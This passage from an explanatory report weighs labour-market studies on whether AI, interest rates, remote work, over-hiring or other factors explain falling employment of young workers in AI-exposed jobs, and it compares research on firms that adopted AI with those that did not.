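Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, make the fullest case that this is what happened. They analysed 238 million American job postings and found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost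 of capital.

They also found that postings for junior and senior jobs in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. If AI were replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones. Both researchers work for Google, which sells AI and has an interest in it not being blamed for unemployment. But economists at the New York Fed ran a similar test in Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) and also found an early decline of similar size for junior and senior roles. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) called this "a more routine macroeconomic story".

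The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which uses estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Jobs with high AI exposure were less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. Young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs also did worse than average whether or not their occupations were sensitive to rates.

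Oddly, Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same work by Zens and colleagues to support their own view, because it found that rate rises do more harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate. The likely explanation is that the study dates from 2020, when the tasks that looked easy to automate were not the ones language models have since learned to do.

The Stanford reply is weaker than it first appears. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on industries that produce goods. The estimates may therefore be a poor guide to how the much steeper rise of 2022 affected a software company or a consultancy. They also cover workers of all ages, and young workers may be more sensitive to rates than older ones.

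Tucker's study of government records provides a better estimate because it measures how whole industries respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy. *You're (not) Hired* reports that AI-exposed industries aren't particularly sensitive to such changes. Monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025, which would be at most 3 percentage points of Tucker's 12% decline.

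Tucker also found no evidence that monetary policy could explain how quickly hiring fell. The estimate may miss rate rises that businesses had expected, so the share due to interest rates could be larger. Still, interest rates look more like a contributing cause than the main one.

### Decline before ChatGPT

Another test of AI's role is when exposed workers' prospects began to worsen. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses state records to estimate the chance that someone in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming unemployment benefits. This chance is normally 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in others. The gap widened during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and began to shrink in early 2022. In some quarters of 2023 to 2025 it had disappeared.

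The timing is difficult to explain with AI. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes computer code, became publicly available in June 2022, but it can't explain why office administrators and legal staff also began to lose their advantage. As AI spread after ChatGPT's release, the risk of unemployment claims in exposed jobs mostly levelled off or fell, except among computer workers in a few states, including California and Washington.

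Frank and colleagues also tested the role of interest rates directly. They found a large effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release, but it almost disappeared when they allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. However, that rate is the same nationwide and rose steeply only once in these years. The effect attributed to interest rates could therefore come from anything else that changed in 2022 and 2023, such as the end of the hiring boom.

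Benefit records miss most new graduates, so Frank and colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage. This shortfall began before ChatGPT came out and hardly changed when it did. These graduates were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, so their difficulties extended beyond work that AI could do.

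This is strong evidence that something other than generative AI started the decline. It is much weaker evidence that AI didn't add to it later, because the job starts on those profiles end in December 2024, before the period when businesses used AI most.

The Dallas Fed was less sceptical about AI's role in Texas. It analysed millions of job postings and found that, after ChatGPT's release, openings fell in occupations whose tasks generative AI can automate. Firms that stayed in business also shifted their postings away from these occupations, so company closures don't explain the result. A shift within firms is harder to attribute to a general slowdown, but it could still reflect remote work or a correction of earlier over-hiring.

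### The pandemic hiring boom

Companies that over-hire usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off. According to the Economic Policy Institute, employment in the tech industry rose and fell with the rest of the private sector between 2007 and 2019, then grew sharply in the early 2020s and has since softened. But the industry employs only about one in ten young graduates, so its slowdown can't directly explain weak hiring elsewhere.

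Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the slump was confined to technology. Excluding computer occupations left the gap between young workers in the jobs most and least exposed to AI essentially unchanged, and excluding technology firms narrowed it only slightly. This is good evidence that the slump went beyond technology, but banks and consultancies may also have hired too many people, and the test doesn't exclude them.

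A broader check is to look at the gap before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked a set of firms from 2018 and compared young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with their employment in the least exposed fifth. The table shows the approximate changes.

| Period | Change in exposed jobs relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| From 2018–19 to mid-2020 | Up 13 points |
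| From mid-2020 to November 2022 | Down 13 points |
| From November 2022 to June 2026 | Down 17 points |

The relative position of exposed jobs fell 30 points from its mid-2020 peak. The first 13 points only reversed the pandemic gain, so they aren't a sign of unusual harm. The other 17 took exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple correction would have stopped once the gain was gone, which happened at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

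That is a reasonable argument against the simplest over-hiring explanation, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT changed anything. The gap fell by about 0.45 points a month in the 29 months before ChatGPT (13 ÷ 29) and by about 0.40 points a month in the 43 months after it (17 ÷ 43). If AI had added to an existing decline, the decline should have sped up. For AI to explain the later period, it must have taken over just as the pandemic correction ended, and at almost the same pace, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

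A correction to over-hiring could also push entry-level hiring below its old level. A company that hired too many 23-year-olds in 2021 may still employ them as 28-year-olds in 2026 and may need few beginners until they leave. The youngest group would then shrink while the older groups held steady, which is the pattern in the payroll data.

### Remote work

Remote work gives employers a more specific reason to avoid beginners. New staff learn a lot from colleagues who sit near them, and managers can't easily see when someone at home is struggling. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) model remote work as making junior staff a worse investment because they take up more of their senior colleagues' time and take longer to become senior themselves.

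Evidence from a large American company supports this mechanism. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) reports that the company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. When the offices reopened, it went back to hiring young workers, except on teams whose members worked in different places. Higher interest rates or AI would not obviously produce that difference between teams in the same company.

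Nationally, unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while it fell slightly among older graduates. Emanuel and her co-authors estimate that remote work explains 64% of the increase up to 2024. This rough estimate is based on the rise in unemployment in jobs that people can do from home, so it may include the effects of other problems in those jobs. But the age difference remained when they held AI exposure constant.

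Lambert and Schindler tested remote work against AI directly, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The two are hard to separate because they affect mostly the same occupations. The correlation between occupations' ranks on AI exposure and remote work is 0.77. The test therefore relies heavily on exceptions such as lawyers, who work remotely more than their AI exposure would suggest, and receptionists, who work remotely less.

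| Effect on the junior share of new hires, per standard deviation | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |
| AI exposure | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |

These figures compare occupations within states. Each factor seems important on its own, but most of the apparent AI effect disappears after accounting for remote work. Lambert and Schindler found similar results when they compared firms. They also found that firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later shifted away from junior staff more than similar firms that hadn't.

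Lambert and Schindler couldn't test the effect of AI as directly as that of remote work, because they had no comparable measure of which firms had adopted AI. Firms that took up remote work were later more likely to invest in AI, according to research that David Deming discusses in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Some of what looks like an effect of remote work could therefore come from AI. Deming thinks remote work first made beginners harder to train and moved office tasks into shared documents and support tickets, where AI could then automate them more easily.

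The Stanford data also suggest that remote work is not the only cause. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists mostly can't work from home, yet young people's employment grew more slowly in AI-exposed jobs like these than in less exposed ones. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Brynjolfsson's team used payroll records and defined junior staff by age, while Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and defined them by job title and work history. Nobody has established which of these differences explains the different results.

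Remote work also doesn't fit the timing perfectly as a cause, since it spread in 2020 and Lambert and Schindler date the sharp fall in junior hiring to late 2022. They suggest that employers changed their hiring only once emergency arrangements had become permanent. Deming sees a decline from early 2022 in the same data, with the junior share already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT appeared. The share eventually fell by 8 to 11 points, so on his reading about half of the drop came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

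Lambert and Schindler's results make it hard to accept a simple comparison of jobs more and less exposed to AI as an estimate of AI's effect. Those results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025. Lambert and Schindler don't claim to have ruled out a strong AI effect on jobs.

### The Stanford controls step by step

To control for another possible cause, such as remote work, researchers compare occupations that are similar in how much of it they have. Suppose young people's employment did 20 points worse in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs. If the gap is only 15 points both among jobs with little remote work and among jobs with a lot of it, then the other 5 points arose because exposed jobs are more often remote.

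Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this method to the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2026. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, so the figures differ slightly from the 19% shortfall. The ranges are calculated from their standard errors.

| Held constant | Shortfall in the most exposed jobs | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
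| Nothing | 17.9 points | 10.8 to 25.0 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 9.8 to 25.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | 6.2 to 24.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | −1.3 to 19.5 |
| All three | 8.0 points | −3.2 to 19.2 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the 17.9-point gap, although the measure used for them is poor. Controlling for remote work reduces the gap by less than 3 points, and controlling for education reduces it by about half. With all three controls, the gap falls to 8 points and is no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced it even if the true gap were zero. This doesn't prove there is no gap, because the range of uncertainty includes both zero and the original 17.9 points.

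Education is the hardest control to interpret. AI-exposed jobs employ far more graduates than other jobs, so anything that hurt young graduates would look like an AI effect. For example, pandemic disruption to schools and universities may have left them less well prepared. Tucker also suggests that rising education levels in exposed occupations may play a part. If more people take a second degree before starting work, fewer will have jobs at 23.

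But controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Language models are particularly good at written, standardised knowledge, which is much of what universities teach. The share of graduates in an occupation may therefore partly measure how much of its work AI can do.

Suppose AI reduced young people's employment by 20% in every graduate occupation and had no effect elsewhere. A comparison among graduate occupations would show no gap, even though AI had caused all the losses. The figures would be identical if poor schooling had led employers to hire 20% fewer young graduates, so controlling for education can't show which of the two caused the losses.

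Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present the 18-point and 9-point estimates as the ends of a range, but the gap could be smaller than 9 points. When they used the larger set of firms available since 2021, controlling for education reduced it from 19.3 points to 5.9. Accounting for causes that none of the controls capture could reduce it further.

The comparison is also difficult because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. There are no graduate jobs with very low exposure to compare with accountants or programmers. Looking at the two kinds of occupation separately gives a mixed picture:

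- In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. Poor preparation at university can't easily explain that.
- In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and AI exposure made much less difference. This is awkward for the AI explanation, because the most exposed graduate jobs should have done clearly worse.

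Frank and colleagues provide another reason to doubt that AI has made a university education less valuable. They used course syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered tasks that AI could do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this material found their first jobs faster, though the difference was very small and more capable students may have chosen those courses. If employers no longer wanted these skills, one would expect these graduates to have taken longer to find work.

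These controls don't directly address the Stanford finding that young people's employment fell mainly in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. That finding is still the best reason to think AI accounts for some of the gap.

### The tax change, offshoring, tariffs and federal cuts

Before 2022, American companies could deduct the full cost of research, including software developers' salaries, from their taxable income in the year they paid it. A change to Section 174 of the tax code then required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. Suppose a start-up takes in $1 million and spends all of it on developers. Under the old rule, it would have no taxable profit. If it can deduct only a fifth of the cost in the first year, it has a taxable profit of $800,000 and owes $168,000 at the 21% corporate rate.

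Losing the immediate tax deduction for domestic research could have discouraged companies from hiring developers at a time when studies might mistake the effect for AI's. Frank and colleagues call this a hypothesis because they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the tax change's effect on jobs. It can't explain much of the wider pattern, because the gap among young workers barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. The gap also kept growing through June 2026, even though Congress restored the deduction in July 2025.

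Offshoring could also remove entry-level jobs, since people in India can often do the work that people in Ohio do from home. Remote work has already widened the area from which firms recruit. Deming reports that fewer than 4% of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace in 2019, while more than 12% of new hires do now.

The Stanford evidence on offshoring is indirect. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do remotely, which would be harder to move abroad. That suggests offshoring isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how many junior jobs in accounting or software have gone overseas. A proper test would compare employers' hiring in the United States with their hiring for the same jobs in other countries.

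Tariffs and federal job cuts came mainly in 2025, too late to have started the decline. The Stanford shortfall had reached 15% by July of that year. If it had grown steadily since ChatGPT's release, about 12 of those 15 points would have accumulated by January.

Tariffs and federal job cuts may have made it harder to find work. Companies that didn't know what their imports would cost had reason to postpone hiring, and dismissed federal staff and contractors may have competed with graduates for office jobs. But tariffs directly affect manufacturers and builders, where many jobs have little exposure to AI. By holding back employment among less exposed young workers, tariffs could even have made the gap between them and more exposed young workers look smaller. Tariffs are a more convincing explanation for the weak national job growth of 2025 than for that gap.

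### When AI could have begun to reduce hiring

Many studies treat November 2022 as the start of AI's effect on jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that this gives employers little time to adopt the technology. Almost half of the decline that the original Stanford study found among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused this, companies would have had to test it, connect it to their own systems, protect their data and reorganise their staff within about six months.

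The tools were hardly ready for that. Early models often made things up, and the version of ChatGPT for large businesses didn't appear until August 2023. At the end of that year, fewer than 6% of American businesses with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

Employers could still have cut hiring in anticipation of AI, which would fit the immediate drop that Tucker found. Even hiring of young people to replace those who had left fell abruptly compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries.

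Frank and colleagues describe an experiment that provides some evidence against this explanation too. Researchers showed employers how much white-collar work AI could do. The employers raised their estimates but didn't change their hiring plans. Instead, they expected higher productivity, new kinds of jobs and more training. Employers may not act as they say they will in an experiment when budgets are tight, but the result makes an immediate, nationwide hiring freeze over ChatGPT less plausible.

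An effect of AI starting in 2024 is more plausible, because by then businesses could buy suitable tools and the models were improving faster. Frank and colleagues cite estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

The Stanford economists found a similar date with their older method, which removes changes that affect a whole firm. With it, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. They concluded that other factors were probably at least partly responsible for the earlier losses. The date is uncertain because that method's results changed substantially when they corrected the data.

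Deming would date the start of any AI effect even later, to the release of Claude Code in May 2025 and the rapid growth of AI agents that followed. If agents had suddenly made many beginners unnecessary, the Stanford gap should have widened faster from about then, but it widened more slowly. It grew by 15 points in the 32 months to July 2025, or about 0.47 points a month, and by 4 points in the next 11 months, or about 0.36 a month. Eleven months may be too short for the full effect to appear.

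Supporters of the AI explanation often stress that the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026). But a single fall in hiring can widen the gap for years. Take again the firm with 100 young analysts, which must hire 25 a year to replace those who turn 26. If it hires only 20 a year, all aged 22, from the start of 2023, and nobody else leaves, the group shrinks as follows:

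| End of year | Analysts aged 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 |
| 2023 | 95 |
| 2024 | 90 |
| 2025 | 85 |
| 2026 | 80 |
| 2027 | 80 |

The firm changed its hiring only once, but the group went on shrinking for four years. The steady growth of the Stanford gap is therefore weak evidence that AI's effect is increasing. A shock in 2022 or 2023 could also have produced it, if hiring stayed low afterwards. But anyone who blames interest rates would have to explain why hiring in exposed jobs didn't recover as rates fell.

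The next year of data should help identify the cause. If it was a one-off drop in hiring around the time of ChatGPT's release, the gap should stop widening by about early 2027. If the gap is still growing at the end of that year, employers must have cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs further, and the events of 2022 will be a much less convincing explanation.

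## Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not

Interest rates, remote work and over-hiring could all have hurt young people in AI-exposed occupations whether or not their employer used AI. Comparing firms helps separate these causes from AI, because two firms can employ the same kinds of worker while only one uses AI. If AI is replacing junior accountants, they should be doing worse at accounting firms that adopted it than at those that didn't.

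Studies that compare AI adopters with other firms disagree about junior jobs. One American study found that these jobs fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while Danish researchers found no difference. Another American study found that the firms spending most on AI took on more beginners. None of these studies found that total employment fell at adopters, which is further evidence against a general wave of job losses.

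### How the comparison works

Most of these researchers use difference-in-differences, which compares the change at adopters with the change at other firms over the same period. Here are two accounting firms, one of which adopted AI in 2023:

| Firm | Junior staff in 2022 | Junior staff in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 100 | 88 | −12% |
| Non-adopter | 50 | 48 | −4% |

Someone who looked only at the adopter might blame AI for the loss of 12 jobs. But the other firm lost 4% of its junior staff without AI, so the estimated effect is smaller:

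−12% − (−4%) = −8 percentage points

That is eight jobs at the adopter. The method compares only the changes, so the adopter's larger starting size doesn't matter.

The method assumes that the number of juniors at both firms would have changed by the same percentage without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. The check can still miss other causes of job losses. For example, if the adopter had hired too many juniors in 2021 and would have lost 10% of them anyway, AI eliminated two jobs rather than the eight that the method estimates.

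### Junior jobs at American adopters

The main evidence that adopters hire fewer beginners comes from *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from 281,000 American firms, up to March 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 10,433 firms had done so, but they were large and employed 16% of the workers in the sample.

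Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. "Junior" refers to the level of the job, not the worker's age.

The decline came from reduced hiring, since fewer juniors left adopters too. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the fall in junior hiring at about 80%, which is probably far too high. They divide a drop of 4.0 hires a quarter by an average of 5.06, which appears to cover all firms. Adopters are much larger and made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the fall was closer to 27% (4 ÷ 15). This smaller figure also fits better with the 9% decline in junior staff. After allowing for 1.1 fewer departures a quarter, the average adopter lost about 2.9 juniors a quarter, or 17 over six quarters, which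 is about 8% of its roughly 226 junior staff.

Some details point to AI specifically. At firms that adopted AI, junior employment in the occupations most exposed to it fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for the same difference at other firms. Senior employment did not fall in this way. Adopters also became less likely to mention tasks that AI can do in junior job ads, although this result is only borderline significant.

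The timing of the fall in junior employment is harder to explain. The main comparison counts a firm as an adopter for the whole period, even if it first advertised an AI job in 2025. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month placed their first such advertisement, so roughly one in twenty of the eventual adopters had advertised an AI job when the fall began. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that the others cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

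They also tracked each firm from its first AI advertisement. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters later and was down 8% after eight quarters. This timing is more consistent with AI as the cause, but only firms that had advertised by early 2023 have eight quarters of data after their first advertisement, so the 8% comes from a small minority of adopters.

Adopters' job advertisements also fell relative to other firms' from early 2023. In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber examined advertisements from more than a million firms between September 2023 and November 2025 and found no such decline. They measured adoption by how many firms in an industry told the Census Bureau they used AI, and by how often a firm's past advertisements asked for AI skills. The more often a firm had asked for these skills, the more jobs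 it later advertised, but the implied increase in 2025 was at most 0.13%, and Liu and Webber don't think AI caused it.

Both results may be right. Liu and Webber's data start after the initial drop that Hosseini and Lichtinger found. Liu and Webber also count all of a firm's job advertisements together, so fewer junior openings and more senior ones could cancel out.

### Danish and British firms

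Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) has the best data on who actually uses AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations such as software development, customer support and accounting. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, so any effect on jobs should have had a chance to appear.

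A workplace counts as an adopter if it encourages staff to use chatbots, as 43% did. Total hours worked changed similarly at adopters and other workplaces, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than 2%. Young people's employment had fallen in several of the 11 occupations, as in the United States, but adopters did not drive the fall. The young share of staff fell at most 0.33 percentage points more at adopters than elsewhere. Even an extra fall that large at every adopter would explain only 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the total decline of about 0.6 points.

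Danish pay records show why these comparisons should include the years before adoption. Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who didn't use them, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed, and the gap hadn't grown since.

A weakness of the Danish comparison is that many people at the other workplaces used AI too. About 41% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work, compared with 76% of those whose employers simply encouraged it. The comparison is therefore between more and less AI use, with a difference of only 35 percentage points. If the effect on jobs grows in proportion to the share of staff using chatbots, the 2% limit would allow an effect of nearly 6% at a workplace that went from no users to all users.

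The workers' accounts may explain why employment didn't change. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had also taken on new work, such as checking AI's output or, for teachers, detecting homework written by AI.

The British evidence looks more like the American evidence. Bouke Klein Teeselink (2025), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, used data from 2021 to 2025 and found that firms highly exposed to AI reduced employment, mainly in junior positions. *UK's 8 Million AI-Exposed Jobs*, a secondary source from Can Robots Take My Job, puts the fall at 5.8% for junior positions and 9.6% at high-paying firms, with almost no change at low-paying firms.

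Klein Teeselink's study compares firms more exposed to AI with firms less exposed to it, as he explained to Singh (2026) in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. People often cite the study alongside research on adopters, but it doesn't observe adoption, so a law firm could count as highly exposed even if it had banned ChatGPT. The result has the same weakness as comparisons of occupations, since remote work or a slump in office hiring could also have affected high-paying firms most.

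### Growth at the firms that spend most on AI

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and handles bill payments, can see which of its customers pay for AI. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked these payments to online career profiles for 21,559 firms, with data up to February 2026. The three researchers work for Ramp or for Revelio Labs, which supplied the profiles. They count a firm as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

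Employment grew 10% in the two years after adoption among the third of adopters that spent the most per employee. SIEPR incorrectly reports this as the figure for all adopters, driven by the highest spenders. The estimates compare each group with similar firms that adopted later.

| | Highest-spending third | Other adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
| Average number of employees | 27 | 193 |
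| Monthly AI spending per employee | $34 | $3 |
| Median growth in the year before adoption | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Estimated effect on employment | +10.2% | −0.6%, could be zero |
| Estimated effect on entry-level employment | +12.0% | −1.7%, could be zero |

The highest-spending firms are so small that they employed only about 5% of the adopters' workers. If the estimates held for firms of every size, these firms gained about 4,500 jobs and the other adopters lost about 4,600. The second figure is far too uncertain to be evidence of a loss, but the study doesn't show that adopters as a whole added jobs.

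AI probably didn't cause all the growth at the highest-spending firms either. Their estimated gain in employment reached 57% after two years, though few firms had been observed for that long. For a firm of 27 people, that would mean 15 extra employees, linked to initial AI spending of about $900 a month. New investment could explain much of this growth. About a third of adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised $10 million may buy AI tools and hire 15 people in the same year. Comparing it with firms that adopted AI later doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of the funding if those firms haven't raised their money yet.

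Headcounts can also miss people whom AI has replaced, because they leave out freelancers. A company that replaced its freelance illustrators with an image generator would show no job loss in any of the employment studies. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines what Ramp's customers spent on online freelance marketplaces. As Kharazian and colleagues describe the results, firms that had relied heavily on freelancers cut that spending and took up AI more intensively, spending about three cents more on AI for each dollar cut. More than half of the firms that hired freelancers in 2022 had stopped by 2025, according to *The Bottom Rung*, an essay by Policy Gradients from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, though some would have stopped anyway.

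### How an adopter can grow while hiring fewer juniors

Total employment can rise at firms that adopt AI while junior hiring falls. Suppose a firm has 100 junior and 150 senior employees. Each year 30 juniors leave or are promoted, and the firm used to hire 30 replacements. After adopting AI it hires only 22, so it has 92 juniors at the end of the year. If its senior staff grows by 10% to 165, total employment rises from 250 to 257, even though the firm hired 27% fewer juniors.

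Firms reacted to earlier kinds of AI in a similar way. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that between 2010 and 2023, demand for labour fell in the tasks most exposed to AI. But firms that adopted AI became more productive and expanded other work, so their total employment changed little.

Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) shows the same imbalance for generative AI. It identifies adopters by their job advertisements, as Hosseini and Lichtinger do. Since October 2022, headcount has grown 27% more at adopters than at other firms. The difference is 31% for senior staff and 6% for junior staff. Adopters were growing faster before they adopted AI, so these figures don't measure its effect.

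Junior employment at adopters rose relative to other firms in this comparison but fell in Hosseini and Lichtinger's, although both used Revelio's data. The tracker covers another year and a different set of firms, and it controls for fewer factors. The evidence that adopters cut junior jobs therefore depends on which firms and years researchers include. The shift towards senior staff is more consistent, at least at larger firms. Among Ramp's customers, the entry-level share of staff fell by half a percentage point at the larger, lower-spending adopters and rose by about one point at the small firms that spent most.

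### Why the studies disagree

Firms don't adopt AI at random, and this can bias the results in either direction. The adopters Ramp studied were already growing quickly, which makes AI look good for employment. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, 24% of adopters were in the information industry, compared with 6% of other firms. If these technology firms had hired too many juniors during the pandemic, the later correction would make AI look harmful.

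Hosseini and Lichtinger reduce this problem by comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm and allowing for different trends in each industry. They also found that, before 2022, adopters didn't react more strongly than other firms to unexpected interest-rate changes. But if a firm had over-hired juniors more than others in its industry, its later cuts would still seem to be caused by AI. Remote work, which often came before investment in AI, could distort the comparison in the same way.

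The studies also mean quite different things by adoption:

| Study | Sign of adoption | Share of firms with it | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work | 3.7% | March 2025 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Encourages staff to use chatbots | 43% of workplaces | December 2024 |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months | 26% | February 2026 |
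| Liu and Webber (firm measure) | Asked for AI skills in job advertisements | 5.5% in 2025 | November 2025 |

A study that defines AI adoption narrowly will count many AI users as non-adopters, which makes any effect look smaller. If AI cuts junior employment by 10% wherever firms use it, and half of the firms counted as non-adopters also use it, junior employment falls by 10% at adopters and by an average of 5% at the others. The study then finds a difference of 5 percentage points, half the true effect.

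Poor measurement may also have affected Lambert and Schindler's finding on remote work, since they could observe which firms offered remote jobs but not which had adopted AI. Policy Gradients points out that when two causes overlap, statistical tests tend to assign their shared effect to the one that is measured better.

Firms may also respond to AI before they adopt it. If employers with and without AI both stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work, comparing them would show no effect, even though those expectations had caused the whole decline in hiring. This could explain why young people's employment fell at both kinds of Danish workplace, but a weak economy could explain it equally well.

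Firms that adopt AI may take customers and staff from their rivals. Suppose two firms have 100 employees each, and the adopter wins a large client from the other and hires the ten people who served it. The adopter now has 110 employees and its rival 90. A difference-in-differences estimate would put the adopter's employment growth 20 percentage points above its rival's, but the two firms still employ 200 people in total.

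Humlum and Vestergaard argue that Danish firms that adopted AI are unlikely to have had much effect on employment at rival firms, because the adopters' own employment hasn't changed. The 11 occupations they studied also kept a steady 20% share of all hours worked. This is a good argument for Denmark, but it doesn't apply to Ramp's highest-spending customers, because they grew.

### Jobs and output in whole local industries

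Counting all the firms in an industry together is one way to account for competition between them. Johnston and Makridis (2026) compared the same industry across American states. Oil and gas companies in Texas, for example, employ more programmers and marketers than those in Oklahoma, so the Texan industry is more exposed to AI. According to one of the two researchers, writing in Policy Gradients, output was about 7% higher and employment about 4% higher where an industry's exposure was one standard deviation higher.

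Output per worker was therefore about 3% higher (1.07 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.03). If AI was responsible, it reduced the labour needed for each unit of output, but the industries sold so much more that they still employed more people.

This result is less likely to be distorted by adopters taking business from local rivals, because it includes those rivals' losses. But firms in Texas could still take customers from firms in Oklahoma. Johnston and Makridis, like Klein Teeselink, measure exposure to AI rather than adoption, and industries that employ many programmers may have been growing for other reasons. The results also don't separate junior from senior jobs, and their co-author writes in the same essay that he has become less sure that young workers are doing fine.

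### AI agents came after most of the data

The Danish data and Hosseini and Lichtinger's data both end before Anthropic released Claude Code in May 2025. They measure how employers responded to chatbots and the early tools built on them, so the Danish finding of no effect larger than 2% can't rule out a larger effect from the more capable agents of 2026. The data also can't show whether agents have made the American decline in junior jobs worse.

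The Ramp data end in February 2026, so only firms that adopted AI by February 2024 have two full years of data after adoption. The long-run estimates therefore come from firms that started with much weaker tools. Revelio's tracker, published in July 2026, is the most recent comparison, but it does the least to separate AI's effect from the faster growth of the firms that adopt it.

Newer data won't entirely solve the problem, because firms that don't use AI are becoming rarer. Researchers will increasingly have to compare firms that use AI in different ways, such as those that let agents complete whole tasks and those whose staff only consult a chatbot.

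## Whether a small effect can grow into a lasting wave

The weak hiring of 2025 continued into autumn 2026, but employers were laying off few people. The shortfall of young workers in AI-exposed jobs was still growing, though more slowly than before. We can't tell from these figures whether AI's effect will grow, because many people who forecast large job losses expect a quiet period first.

### Goldman Sachs' forecast that AI could displace 9% of workers

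In October 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026).

Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. A Chinese report on his research note, 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, gives the historical relationship he used. Each 1% productivity gain from new technology raised job losses by up to 0.6 percentage points and reduced hiring by about 0.2 points:

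15 × 0.6 = 9%

15 × 0.2 = 3%

The result depends on the 15% productivity assumption and on AI displacing as many people per unit of productivity as earlier technologies did. In August 2025 Goldman made the same productivity assumption but estimated that AI would displace only 6% to 7% of workers. The higher figure therefore seems to reflect a new reading of how many workers earlier technologies displaced, not a higher estimate of what AI can do.

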